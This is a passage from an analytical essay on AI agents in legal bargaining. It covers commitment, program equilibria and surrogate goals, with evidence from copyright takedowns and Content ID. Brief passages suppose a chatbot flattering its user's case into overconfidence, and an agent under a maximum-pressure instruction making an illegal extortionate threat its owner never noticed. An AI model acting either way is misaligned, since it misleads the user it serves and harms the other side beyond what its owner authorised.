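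He also thought it remarkable that people had no simple, universal way to make such commitments. AI agents might come close to providing one, because software can follow an instruction without getting embarrassed or being tempted by a compromise. The other side would still have to believe that the agent's owner will not intervene.

### When a low demand weakens a threat

A claimant who can't commit to suing may have to ask for more money than she would like. Nalebuff (1987), in *Credible Pretrial Negotiation*, showed that a claimant can undermine her own threat to sue by demanding too little. Recipients who expect to do badly in court accept a low demand, so only those with very good defenses refuse it. Once the claimant realizes this, she may no longer want to sue them.

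Suppose a claimant knows only that her chance of winning $10,000 is equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 60%, and that a trial would cost her $2,500 and the recipient $1,000. If her threat to sue were certain, her best demand would be $3,500, and recipients with less than a 25% chance of losing would refuse it. Those recipients would lose 22.5% of the time on average, so the claims against them would be worth $2,250, less than the $2,500 cost of suing. Without that certainty, she would drop the case after a refusal, so some recipients who would otherwise have paid would refuse too.

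She therefore has to demand $4,000. Defendants with less than a 30% chance of losing now refuse, and their average chance of losing is 25%, so suing is just worth the cost. An agent bound to sue after any refusal removes this constraint.

| | Claimant is free to drop the case | Agent is bound to sue if refused |
|---|---|---|
| Best demand | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| Share of recipients who refuse and go to court | 25% | 12.5% |
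| What the claimant gets on average, after costs | $3,000 | $3,031 |
| What the recipient pays on average, including costs | $3,875 | $3,469 |

The commitment helps the recipient more than the claimant. Nalebuff likewise concludes that the defendant wants the claimant's threat to be credible. But the limit matters only when suing is expensive compared with the claim. If a trial cost the claimant $1,500, she could sue everyone who refused to pay $3,500 and still profit, so she wouldn't need the binding agent to make her threat credible.

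### The escalation game

The recipient can commit too. In the $10,000 dispute at the original costs, settling the strong claim saves the two sides $8,000 in legal costs, and they have to divide this saving. Suppose each side can either stay flexible or commit before hearing from the other. A committed claimant will sue unless it gets $6,000, and a committed recipient will pay nothing.

| | Recipient stays flexible | Recipient commits |
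|---|---|---|
| Claimant stays flexible | Pays $3,000; each side saves $4,000 | Pays nothing; claimant saves $1,000, recipient saves $7,000 |
| Claimant commits | Pays $6,000; claimant saves $7,000, recipient saves $1,000 | They go to court and save nothing |

The savings are measured against going to court. A claimant who gives up "saves" $1,000 because a lawsuit would have lost that much.

Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Against a flexible opponent, a side gets $7,000 by committing instead of $4,000. Against a committed one, it gets $1,000 by giving way instead of nothing. If both sides know that the claimant always commits, the recipient gives way and nobody sues. It is also stable for the recipient to commit and the claimant to give way. But two strangers who choose at the same time can't tell which of them should give way.

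If neither side has any reason to expect the other to give way, the equilibrium is for each to commit 75% of the time. A committed side then gets $7,000 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, while a flexible side gets $4,000 a quarter of the time and $1,000 otherwise. Both average $1,750. Both sides commit in 56% of disputes (75% × 75%), and those disputes go to court. Each side saves $1,750 on average, compared with $4,000 if neither could commit.

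If AI cut each side's costs to $200, the two sides would have only $400 to divide by settling. With the same proportions in each box of the table, 56% of disputes would still go to court, but the average waste would fall from $4,500 to $225 per dispute.

The $3,000 settlement assumes that a flexible claimant's threat is somewhat credible, as it can be when the costs of a lawsuit come in stages. If the recipient is sure that a flexible claimant would give up, the recipient can pay nothing without committing to refuse, and committing would only risk a lawsuit. In that case, only the claimant has a use for an agent that can't back down.

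### Commitments that might not hold

Real commitments often fail, because people find a way out or decide that the embarrassment of backing down is bearable. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, used this to explain why bargaining breaks down. As Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, describes the model, neither side knows how hard it will be to back down until after it has made its demand. Each may demand a lot in the hope that it will be stuck with its demand and the other side won't. If both are stuck, there is no deal. When being stuck is unlikely, every equilibrium includes some risk of no deal.

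Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) assumed instead that each commitment holds with a fixed probability. According to Dutta, both sides in their model always demand everything. The escalation game gives a similar result. If commitments hold half the time, each side does better by trying to commit, whatever the other side does. Both sides therefore try, and the 25% of disputes in which both commitments hold go to court. That share rises to 49% when commitments hold 70% of the time. Above 75%, it stays at 56% because each side becomes more cautious and tries less often. Unreliable commitments therefore do less damage in this game than reliable ones, even though more people try them.

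Dutta criticizes this kind of model because a greedy demand in it is as likely to succeed as a modest one. In his version, both sides learn roughly how much each would lose by backing down, and that loss can take any value in a range. Someone who asks for nearly everything gives the other side little reason to concede, so the demand is more likely to fail. For example, a recipient who would lose $7,000 in court saves only $100 by paying a demand for $6,900. If large losses from backing down are likely enough, both sides can ask for half, and disagreement disappears.

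A laboratory experiment supports the more hopeful prediction. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs divide €12. The proposer made a take-it-or-leave-it offer and kept €2 if the responder refused. In some games, the responder could first commit to a minimum. In theory, the responder should choose €10, which the proposer would have to accept, but responders chose only about half of the €12. When both could commit, both chose about half, even though proposers had nothing to gain from committing.

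By the later rounds, people who could commit reached a deal almost every time, while people playing the ordinary take-it-or-leave-it game still often failed to. Chlaß and Miettinen think people's sense of fairness best explains this. A tenant and a landlord who each believe the other is lying don't have the obvious fair answer that two strangers have when they split a sum from an experimenter. The computer also enforced every commitment, so nobody had to wonder whether a threat was real.

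Other experiments they review are less reassuring. A 2001 study found that sending a delegate with visible incentives helped the side that sent one, as Schelling expected. In a 2024 study, people made the same commitments whether or not they knew the other side had committed. If people ignore the other side's commitments, announcing one early won't prevent both sides from committing to incompatible demands.

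### Agents that can read each other's instructions

Software allows a kind of commitment that people can rarely make, because one program can read another before acting. Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a program equilibrium in 2004. Each player chooses a program, which takes the other player's code as input and then acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player would do better by switching to another.

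The simplest useful program, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls CliqueBot, cooperates only with copies of itself. In the escalation game, both sides could use a program that settles for $3,000 if the other program is identical, and otherwise makes the toughest commitment available. A claimant who switched to another program would face a recipient committed to paying nothing, and would save $1,000 instead of $4,000. The recipient would lose just as much by switching, so neither side switches and they settle without going to court.

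The drawback is that a program with one extra space would no longer be identical. A more forgiving program has a small chance of settling outright, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its decision. Without this chance, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

In the example, any payment from $0 to $6,000 is possible in some program equilibrium, because each side needs only to do at least as well as it could by giving way. The theory therefore doesn't predict a particular settlement. An equilibrium of the ordinary game is also a program equilibrium, because a program can ignore its input and always do the same thing. For example, a firm whose program always refuses and a claimant whose program always gives up are in program equilibrium.

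Few parties to a dispute would publish their code, but *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes a similar case in which one company reads another's bylaws. A claimant who could read an insurer's rules for handling claims would learn which threats the insurer takes seriously. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes that language models read the other side's code and infer what it will do, instead of trying to prove it. That makes the idea more practical, but an inference can be wrong, and a firm could show one program and run another.

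### Why agents may choose not to look

In an equilibrium, each side's choice is the best response to what the other side actually does. This is a demanding assumption when the sides are strangers, and DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* drops it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems, published the model in June 2026. The model applies to any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including legal settlements.

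Each agent eventually chooses a program that sets what it will demand and what it will do if the talks fail. The program can be conditional, so that an agent might demand everything if it can prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. Before choosing the whole program, an agent can commit to part of it, for instance by ruling out anything less than half, and settle the details later. It can also open or close the channels through which it would learn of the other side's commitments. Once each agent knows the other's program, they bargain. If their demands are incompatible, each does what its program requires, which may mean going to court.

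Suppose a landlord's agent can check a shared server to see what a tenant's agent has committed to. Checking would keep the two from making incompatible commitments. But if the tenant knows that the landlord's agent checks first, the tenant has a reason to commit to a higher demand, because the landlord's agent will probably adapt to it. The landlord may do better by committing without looking, and the tenant may reason the same way. So each side can have a motive not to learn what it needs to know to reach an equilibrium.

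Schelling described a similar problem with letters. Two people who each sign a final offer before the other's arrives can end up bound to incompatible prices, and someone known to be unreachable has an advantage because no message can deter him. Courts take away much of this advantage because a person who ignores a summons, unlike one who ignores a demand letter, loses by default.

DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully believable, that neither side has private information and that reputation plays no role. He acknowledges that these are simplifications but expects the first two to make little difference to the best remedies. They matter more for predicting small legal disputes, where the recipient often mainly wants to know whether the claimant will sue.

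### Making a collision cheaper

If collisions can't be ruled out, the two sides can still agree in advance to make them less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements in 2022. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines one as a change to both sides' programs that leaves each side at least as well off as before, whatever the original programs were. One way to achieve this is renegotiation, in which the programs first work out what would have happened and, if the result would have been wasteful, replace it with something better for both sides.

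Suppose one agent must sue unless it gets $6,000 and the other must refuse to pay anything. Both owners keep these demands but add an instruction that takes effect only if the other side has added it too. If the demands conflict, the instruction sends the dispute to an online arbitrator, who charges each side $200, instead of to court. If the arbitrator is as likely as a court to rule for the claimant, the claimant expects to gain $3,800 instead of losing $1,000, and the recipient expects to lose $4,200 instead of $7,000.

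The guarantee holds only for a given pair of programs, so it doesn't cover owners who respond by choosing tougher ones, as they would in this example. The claimant now gains $4,800 from a collision but only $1,000 from giving way, and the recipient gains $2,800 instead of $1,000. Both would always commit, so every dispute would go to the arbitrator. That is still much better than the escalation game, since each dispute would cost $400 in fees instead of risking $8,000. But cheap arbitration could attract weak claims that nobody would have taken to court.

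Baumann proposed surrogate goals, a special case of the same idea, in 2017. The owner gives the agent a harmless extra goal so that the other side will threaten that instead of something the owner values. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes attempts to make an agent built on a language model respond to the substitute threat as it would to the original.

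Suppose a tenant can threaten a lawsuit that would cost her $1,000 on average and her landlord $7,000. The landlord tells his agent to take it just as seriously if she instead threatens to give $900 of her own money to charity. She prefers the second threat because it would cost her $100 less to carry out. The agent offers what it would have offered to avoid a lawsuit, so she is no worse off. If the talks fail, she donates the $900 and the landlord avoids a $7,000 loss.

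The arrangement is odd, but the landlord pays no more than he would have paid anyway. Unlike a commitment never to give in, it doesn't harm the tenant, and the landlord doesn't have to work out which side has the stronger position. It works only if the tenant believes the agent will treat the two threats alike. The substitute must also be expensive for the sender, or every bluffer would use it. And it can't replace a lawsuit worth bringing. If suing cost the tenant $200, she would expect to gain $3,800 in court and would have no reason to threaten a donation instead.

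### The owner can switch the agent off

The main objection to the fifth view is that most owners can stop their agents. If the recipient refuses to pay, the claimant with the strong claim can shut down the agent and avoid a lawsuit that would lose them $1,000. A recipient who understands this will refuse. Most agents in use only draft messages for people to send, so their threats don't commit anyone to sue.

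A claimant could try to make her threat to sue credible by leaving $1,500 with a third party, who keeps it if she drops the case without being paid. Dropping the case would then cost her more than suing. For the weak claim, which has a 5% chance of winning, the deposit would have to exceed $4,500.

Schelling saw that the parties to a contract of this kind can renegotiate it. After a refusal, the third party gets nothing if the claimant sues, so it would accept $100 to release her. The deposit works only if the third party has a reputation for never renegotiating. A company that runs negotiating agents for thousands of claimants might build that reputation, much as insurers have. If it demanded $6,000 on strong claims and always sued when recipients refused, it would gain on average as long as more than one in seven recipients paid. Even if the commitment itself were free, it would be riskier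 on weak claims, where the company could collect at most $3,500 and would lose $4,500 in court, so more than 56% of recipients would have to pay.

Legal rules also make binding commitments difficult. Under US ethics rules, the client decides whether to settle, so a claimant can't bind her lawyer to reject an offer that she later wants to accept. Plaintiffs can also usually withdraw their lawsuits early, so an agent that files automatically doesn't commit its owner to going to trial.

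Extortion law also limits what agents can threaten. A threat to sue over a genuine claim is ordinarily legal, but threatening to report someone to the police or reveal a secret unless they pay may be a crime. An agent told to apply as much pressure as possible could make an illegal threat without its owner noticing. Recipients sometimes call ordinary demands extortion too. In New York Law Journal's *Some Important Tips on How to Win a MeToo Case* (2023), a lawyer describes defendants trying to turn routine settlement talks into a claim of criminal extortion.

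### Commitments that already work

The commitments that are hardest to undo tend to cost money. *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, a textbook chapter by Rasmusen (2005), uses nuisance suits to show how spending money early can make a threat credible. For the strong claim, a nonrefundable advance of $1,500 to a lawyer would make the threat credible, and an equal split would then give a settlement of $3,750, or $2,250 after the advance. The weak claim would need an advance of more than $4,500 to obtain at most $3,500. Paying in advance therefore helps only the strong claim, while a free commitment might help the weak one too.

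Filing a lawsuit is the most common commitment of this kind. Hubbard (2018) shows that a recipient may do best by stalling until the claimant files, even when both sides know all the facts and bargaining is free. The two sides then settle only after the claimant has paid to file. An agent that was certain to file after 30 days could save the claimant that expense if the recipient believed it would file.

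Recipients can make costly commitments too. Lavie and Tabbach (2020) discuss a defendant who makes a low offer and promises to double the award if the claimant refuses the offer and wins. In the $10,000 dispute, this promise costs the recipient $500 on average against the weak claim and $4,000 against the strong one, so making it suggests that the recipient expects to win. But they find that such promises are mostly not feasible unless the claimant also pays the defendant something.

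Overconfidence can commit a claimant to suing even without a contract. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by Bar-Gill (2006) in which optimism persists among lawyers and clients because it gets them better settlements. A claimant who sincerely believes she has a 60% chance of winning expects to gain $1,000 from a $5,000 lawsuit. She will sue, and the recipient of her demand may pay to avoid the lawsuit even though her true chance is 40%. A chatbot that flatters its user's case could therefore do more to make her threats believable than any letter it writes. If the recipient's chatbot also encourages overconfidence, the two sides are more likely to end up in court.

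### Recipients can commit never to pay

A recipient does best to commit before a threat arrives, because a binding refusal can persuade the sender not to make one. Schelling notes that people often defend a refusal by saying that if they gave in once, they would have to do it for everyone. A large firm with thousands of disputes can say that convincingly, and it could also give its agent no authority to pay anyone without a court order.

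If suing costs $5,000 in the $10,000 dispute, a claimant who knows about this policy gives up unless the chance of winning is better than 50%, so even the strong claim brings nothing. The policy stops working if suing costs only $200, because the claimant with the strong claim sues anyway and the recipient expects to lose $7,000, including $3,000 spent on a defense. Most US states also require insurers to handle their customers' claims in good faith, which makes a blanket refusal risky. So commitments give firms the greatest advantage over claimants who can't afford to sue, and cheaper lawsuits reduce that advantage.

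### What the view predicts

If this view is right, sending many more free letters should change settlements very little, while a new way to make threats binding should change them a lot. Binding commitments should also move settlements away from the middle of the range. Claimants who commit first should get close to the most the recipient would pay, and recipients who commit first should pay little or nothing.

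Breakdowns should be rare but costly. A recipient who learns of a binding threat in time will usually pay, and a claimant who learns of a binding refusal will usually give up. That leaves disputes in which both sides committed before hearing from each other. These would be hard to settle later, because neither side could change its position, and both would pay for a full trial. The 56% figure applies to strangers who choose blindly, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Firms and lawyers who deal with each other regularly should do better. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* presents a model in which bargainers who know each other well agree immediately.

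Asking both sides to estimate the outcome would help to distinguish breakdowns caused by incompatible commitments from others. When a case goes to court because of over-optimism, the two sides disagree about the claimant's chances, but sides with incompatible commitments could both put the chance at 40% and still end up at trial.

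## Do recipients resist automated demands? Evidence from takedown notices

Copyright owners were sending automated legal demands long before chatbots could write letters, and they now send billions a year. Google and its subsidiary YouTube publish figures on what happens to them, so copyright is the best place to see whether recipients resist demands that cost almost nothing to send. Unlike in a dispute over a deposit, the demand goes to a platform, while the person who stands to lose something is the user who uploaded the material.

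### Who pays at each step

The procedure comes from the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) describes it as a compromise between copyright owners and platforms. A platform can be liable when its users post infringing material, but the Act protects it if it quickly removes whatever a copyright owner complains about in a short notice. The uploader can then send a counter-notice asserting a right to use the material. After a counter-notice, YouTube restores the video unless the copyright owner shows within 10 business days that it has started legal action.

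| Step | Who has to act | What acting costs | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Copyright owner | Almost nothing if software sends it | The material stays up |
| Removal | Platform | Very little | The platform may be liable |
| Counter-notice | Uploader | Explaining the legal right, giving an address, risking a lawsuit | The material stays down |
| Lawsuit | Copyright owner | The cost of suing, Cp | The material goes back up |

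A platform has little reason to read a takedown notice closely. Suppose it earns $1 from a video and would owe $10,000 for keeping an infringing one. Removing the video is cheaper unless the chance that the notice is valid is below 1 in 10,000. Fiala and Husovec (*Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, 2022) point out that platforms face hardly any legal risk for removing lawful material and worry mainly about bad publicity. They describe a 2004 test in which a researcher posted an 1871 work by a famous Dutch author, stated on the page that it was in the public domain, and then complained about it in the name of an invented owner. Seven of ten Dutch internet providers removed or blocked the page.

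The uploader has more to consider, because a counter-notice must include the address the copyright owner would need to sue. Suppose a video is worth $100 to the uploader and a lawsuit would cost $3,000 to defend. If the chance of being sued is 1%, the expected cost is $30, so the counter-notice is worth sending. An uploader who guesses that the chance is 10% expects to lose $300 and doesn't send one. On YouTube the actual chance is below 1%, but few uploaders are likely to know that.

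### Five billion requests to Google

Google Search received more than five billion requests to remove links in 2025, or nearly 10,000 a minute, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. In 2010, it processed 250,000. Link-Busters, a company that works for book publishers, sent 3.2 billion of the 2025 requests.

Google removed the link in response to about 54% of takedown requests. Another 35% concerned pages that Google had not yet indexed, which it blocked from appearing in future results, and 8% repeated earlier requests. It refused about 3%. Google granted about 95% of the requests that were neither repeats nor about unindexed pages. In 2016, when it received far fewer requests, it acted on 97.5%, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*.

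Google still refused about 150 million requests. Rights holders have asked it to remove Wikipedia entries, New York Times articles and government websites. TorrentFreak finds that Google is good at spotting such mistakes when the site has a certain audience and reputation, so owners of obscure sites may be less protected.

Senders ask Google to remove pages it hasn't indexed because each request costs them very little. Pirate sites keep creating new addresses, and the senders' software finds or predicts them before Google does. Nobody would pay a lawyer to complain about a page that doesn't appear in search results. In earlier interviews, Urban and colleagues found a feedback loop in which automated sending led large platforms to automate their processing, and the system became more expensive and complex to run. Most of the platforms they surveyed still received few notices and had people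 review them, but some feared a surge in notices that would force them to buy software they couldn't afford.

### How Content ID differs from a legal notice

YouTube handles nearly all copyright complaints through a private system called Content ID. Approved rights holders, such as record labels and film studios, supply reference files. YouTube's software compares uploads with these files and makes a claim when it finds a match. The rights holder can block the video, but over 90% of the time it takes the advertising revenue instead. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* says that a claim affects the video but usually not the uploader's channel.

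An uploader can dispute a claim, but the dispute goes to the rights holder rather than to a neutral judge. The rights holder has 30 days to release the claim or reinstate it, and if it doesn't respond, the claim lapses. If the uploader appeals a reinstated claim, the rights holder has seven days to drop it or send a formal removal request. The DMCA's counter-notice and deadline for suing apply only after that request. A removal also brings a copyright strike, and an uploader with several strikes can lose the channel.

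YouTube processed 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes. Those who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of the time. In 10,698 cases, the claim reached the stage at which the rights holder had to sue or give up, and fewer than 1% of these, or at most 106, led to a lawsuit.

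YouTube's more detailed figures for the second half of 2023 make it possible to see where uploaders drop out.

| Stage, July to December 2023 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 1,016 million | |
| Uploader disputed the claim | 4.18 million | 0.4% of claims |
| Rights holder reinstated the claim | 1.41 million | 34% of disputes |
| Uploader appealed after losing the dispute | 84,665 | 6% of reinstated claims |
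| Rights holder rejected the appeal | 81,833 | 46% of all 179,008 appeals |
| Uploader withdrew the appeal or deleted the video | 68,347 | 84% of rejected appeals |
| Uploader sent a counter-notice | 2,996 | 22% of the 13,486 videos removed |
| Rights holder sued | Under 30 | Under 1% of counter-notices |

(The appeals include 94,343 from uploaders who skipped the dispute stage, which YouTube allows for some blocked videos.)

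After losing a dispute, 94% of uploaders gave up, although those who appealed won more than half the time. The ones who gave up probably had weaker cases on average, so they would have won less often. Most uploaders who lost an appeal also gave up, which avoided a removal and a strike. Some may have known the claim was right, and others may have had a good case but feared losing their channel.

### Are the undisputed claims right?

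Uploaders got about 8.7 million claims overturned in 2025, which is 0.35% of the total. Some of those claims may have been valid, because a rights holder can lose a dispute just by missing the deadline. Nobody knows how many of the undisputed claims were wrong, and the published figures don't rule out an error rate many times higher than 0.35%. If undisputed claims were wrong as often as uploaders win disputes, there would be about 1.7 billion wrong claims a year, though that is surely far too high, since people mostly dispute the claims they think are wrong.

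Uploaders may rarely object because most claims are right. Someone who puts a hit song in a holiday video knows who owns the song, and may lose only the little advertising revenue the video would have earned, so they have no reason to object. YouTube takes this view, and argues that its process offers real recourse in the rare cases when uploaders do object.

The other reading is that people are afraid to dispute. After YouTube published its first figures, for early 2021, EFF collected accounts from creators who feared that a dispute would lead to a formal notice, a strike and finally the loss of the channel they depended on for income. One music reviewer accepted every claim and lost most or all direct income from the videos rather than spend months fighting. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We Learn Through Mistakes*, interviewed creators and found that most censored themselves or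 changed their work before posting it, partly because they could not use the appeals process. Dispute statistics don't include videos that people never post. Other creators object outside the official process. Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein (2024), in *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, study videos in which creators publicly challenge the claims against them.

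An independent test suggests that both readings may be right. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode. Content ID claimed 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have claimed. Bechtold and colleagues blame the wrongful claims on copyright trolls.

The share of YouTube's claims that are wrong may differ from the test's 45%, because it depends on how many uploads contain music that nobody is entitled to claim. If 50 in every 1,000 uploads do, then at the test's error rates Content ID would make about 523 correct claims on the other 950 and 23 wrong ones on these 50, so about 4% of all claims would be wrong. With 2.5 billion claims, that is roughly 100 million wrong claims a year. Uploaders disputed about an eighth as many, so they would still leave nearly nine in ten of the wrong claims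 unchallenged. The 50 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

### Small senders made more mistakes than machines

Urban and colleagues published the best-known study of the notices themselves in 2016, so its figures are dated. They drew a random sample from 108 million takedown requests sent over six months, nearly all of them automated and about Google's web search, and had law students check the sample by hand. Google helped fund the study but had no say in its methods or results. In 4.2% of the requests, the linked material did not match the work the sender named, which implies about 4.5 million such mistakes in six months. In total, 28.4% of the requests raised some doubt about their validity, most commonly because the sender had not clearly identified the work or the material. About 7% raised a question of fair use, the US exception that can cover uses such as parody and criticism.

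A second sample, of requests about Google's image search, came mostly from individuals and small businesses acting for themselves. One person had sent 53% of them. Fiala and Husovec, in *Using Experimental Evidence to Design Optimal Notice and Takedown Process*, report that 36.8% of the other requests raised doubts, as did 70.2% of all requests in the sample. Small senders therefore made mistakes more often than automated systems did, but they also had harder cases. They mostly complained about blogs, personal websites and social media, while over two-thirds of the automated requests concerned file-sharing and file-search sites, where infringement is easier to recognize.

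More recent figures from YouTube show the same pattern. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual Content ID claims and 0.54% of automatic ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Comparing recordings with a reference file is much easier than judging whether a landlord kept a deposit unfairly, so a low error rate here doesn't mean that AI-written demands in other disputes will be equally accurate.

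### False notices and trusted senders

Anyone can ask YouTube to remove a video through a public web form. In 2025, YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of these requests to be probable false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other removal tools, which are open only to approved users. Some senders pose as a celebrity or a large company. Others want to remove a competitor's video or an unflattering one, or falsely claim to have made a work before its real author did. YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for abusing its copyright tools.

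Recipients resist more often when the demands are worse. In late 2023, uploaders sent counter-notices against 7.5% of removals made through the public form but fewer than 2% of those made through the restricted tools, although they lost the video in both cases. By 2025, the public form's share had risen to 9.9%, or about 267,000 counter-notices.

In the 2023 figures, though, YouTube forwarded only 21% of counter-notices to the copyright owner and rejected 76%, because they left out required details or gave no legal reason. An uploader might write, for example, that they credited the owner, which isn't the same as having permission. A chatbot could easily correct that mistake, so AI might help recipients write valid counter-notices. Nobody has tested whether such help explains any of the rise since 2023.

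YouTube's main defense against false claims is to limit who can make claims automatically. In 2025, 7,626 rights holders had access to Content ID, and the 4,454 that used it made an average of about 560,000 claims each. By comparison, 295,531 people used the public form. YouTube regularly reviews rights holders' access and can revoke it. Senders have to qualify for access up front instead of paying a lawyer for each demand.

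Content ID fails badly when a dishonest sender gains access or an honest one makes a mistake. After a news channel supplied it with public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover, Content ID made claims against other channels using the same footage, including NASA's own. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* notes that US prosecutors indicted two men in 2021 over false YouTube claims worth millions of dollars. Restricting access also excludes honest people. Bechtold and colleagues found that major record labels got better enforcement than independent ones, and they attribute this mainly to YouTube's rules on access.

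### An experiment with a paid referee

Fiala and Husovec tested whether people would resist more if resistance could succeed. In their experiment, 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands played a game that never mentioned copyright. One player, in the platform's position, had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. Half the mazes did. Answering yes stood for a takedown and took 4 of 10 tokens from the other player, in the uploader's position, whether or not the answer was correct. Wrongly answering no raised the platform player's risk of losing all their earnings from that set of five rounds by 10 percentage points, while wrongly answering yes carried no penalty.

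The uploader could spend 2 tokens on a counter-notice, which had only a 25% chance of getting the platform player to reconsider. Even if the platform player always gave in after reconsidering, the uploader would recover 4 tokens a quarter of the time, an average of 1 token for the 2 spent. Uploaders learned this, and sent counter-notices against 20% of takedowns in the first 15 rounds but 12% in the last 15. In those later rounds, platform players made the wrong initial decision 42% of the time, and 72% of their mistakes were wrongful takedowns.

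In a second version, an uploader whose counter-notice failed could pay 5 tokens to go to an outside referee. An uploader who won received 8 tokens from the platform player and got back the 4 lost in the takedown, ending the round with 11 tokens. An uploader who lost ended with minus 1, and one who accepted the takedown ended with 6. If the platform player would not give in, fighting was worthwhile for anyone at least 58% sure of being right.

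| Last 15 rounds | Without referee | With referee |
|---|---|---|
| Takedowns that drew a counter-notice | 12% | 44% |
| Rounds that ended with the correct outcome | 58% | 75% |
| Platform player's average earnings per round | 9.44 | 8.22 |
| Uploader's average earnings per round | 7.24 | 8.19 |

Uploaders took 90 of 97 possible cases to the referee and won 64% of them. Most of the improvement came from these rulings. The threat of a referee made platform players' first decisions more accurate only when the maze was easy. Fining a platform for mistakes doesn't make its decisions more accurate when it has too little time to work out who is right.

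The referee in the game never made a mistake, unlike any real one, and no player represented the copyright owner. But the result is some evidence against the fear that people don't resist because they don't care. The same kind of students, with the same 4 tokens at stake, objected more than three times as often when they had a remedy that worked.

### Outside referees in the European Union

The EU has since set up a similar system. Its Digital Services Act lets users take disputes with a platform to certified outside bodies, usually for free, while the platform pays the costs. The main difference from the experiment is that the platform doesn't have to follow the ruling.

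Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes about platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre doesn't take copyright cases, so its results can be used to judge whether outside review works but not whether copyright claims are right. It ruled against the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases where it could examine the material. In another 7,378 cases, or 72% of all its decisions, the platform never sent the material, so the centre ruled for the user by default.

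A platform that ignores the centre gets a ruling against it but is free to disregard that ruling, unlike a defendant who ignores a lawsuit. Users sent the centre more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, and it obtained the material for fewer than 150. YouTube at first supplied nothing, so the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes, Black Belt News Network reported in October 2025. YouTube said the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, but has since begun to send material.

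Compliance varies widely between platforms. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights, a Berlin dispute settlement body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded. The outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and users choose which cases to bring, so the 84.4% is weak evidence about platforms' other decisions.

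People do object in large numbers when objecting is easy. According to European Commission figures cited in Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026), users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them.

### Which view the notices support

Takedown notices are evidence against a general rule that recipients ignore threats that cost almost nothing to send. Google grants nearly as large a share of requests as it did in 2016, even though it receives far more of them. Removing a link costs Google almost nothing and refusing might cost it a great deal, so it has reason to comply even if it doesn't believe the sender would sue. In contrast, recipients of the patent company MPHJ's letters would have had to pay the money themselves, and nearly all of them refused.

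Takedown notices also differ from demand letters in what happens if the recipient does nothing. Someone who ignores a demand letter keeps the money unless the sender sues, while an uploader who ignores a takedown notice loses the video. Ignoring a notice is therefore more like ignoring a lawsuit than ignoring a letter, which favors the view that demands that take little effort to send succeed against people who don't answer. If so, senders should drop most claims once the recipient responds, and rights holders do give up two-thirds of disputed Content ID claims and almost never sue. But honest senders correcting their mistakes would produce the same pattern, so these figures can't establish how much of this is exploitation.

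There is also good evidence that cheap demands help people with valid claims. By the end of 2024, rights holders had received more than $12 billion in advertising revenue through Content ID, almost entirely without going to court. If most claims are valid, that is a very cheap way to enforce rights that are each worth little. But the rights holder sets the terms and the uploader can mainly accept them or object, so few of these outcomes resemble negotiated settlements.

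Both sides have automated, which fits the prediction that everyone will do more work, but the extra work has stayed with the platforms. Almost none of it has reached the courts, because uploaders usually give up, and copyright owners usually drop the matter when an uploader persists.

The 10-day deadline supports the view that commitments matter more than messages. After a counter-notice, the copyright owner must sue within 10 days or let the video return, and more than 99% of the time the owner doesn't sue. An uploader with a good case who reaches this stage will therefore almost always get the video back. In the second half of 2023, fewer than 3,000 uploaders reached it, out of a billion claims.

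## Does pressure from a machine work? Evidence from debt collection

A borrower who ignores a lawsuit over a credit card bill can lose part of every paycheck, a heavier penalty than the loss of a video for ignoring a takedown notice. Lenders have used software to phone late payers since at least 2018, and one of them measured in an experiment how much less people pay when software calls instead of a person. Court records show what later happens to borrowers who never respond.

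### From reminder to default judgment

A lender usually texts and emails first, then phones. If that fails, it may hire a collection agency or sell the debt to a debt buyer, a firm that pays a fraction of the amount owed and keeps whatever it collects. According to The Journalist's Resource, federal law requires a written notice to state the amount and the deadline for disputing it. Whoever owns the debt can then sue.

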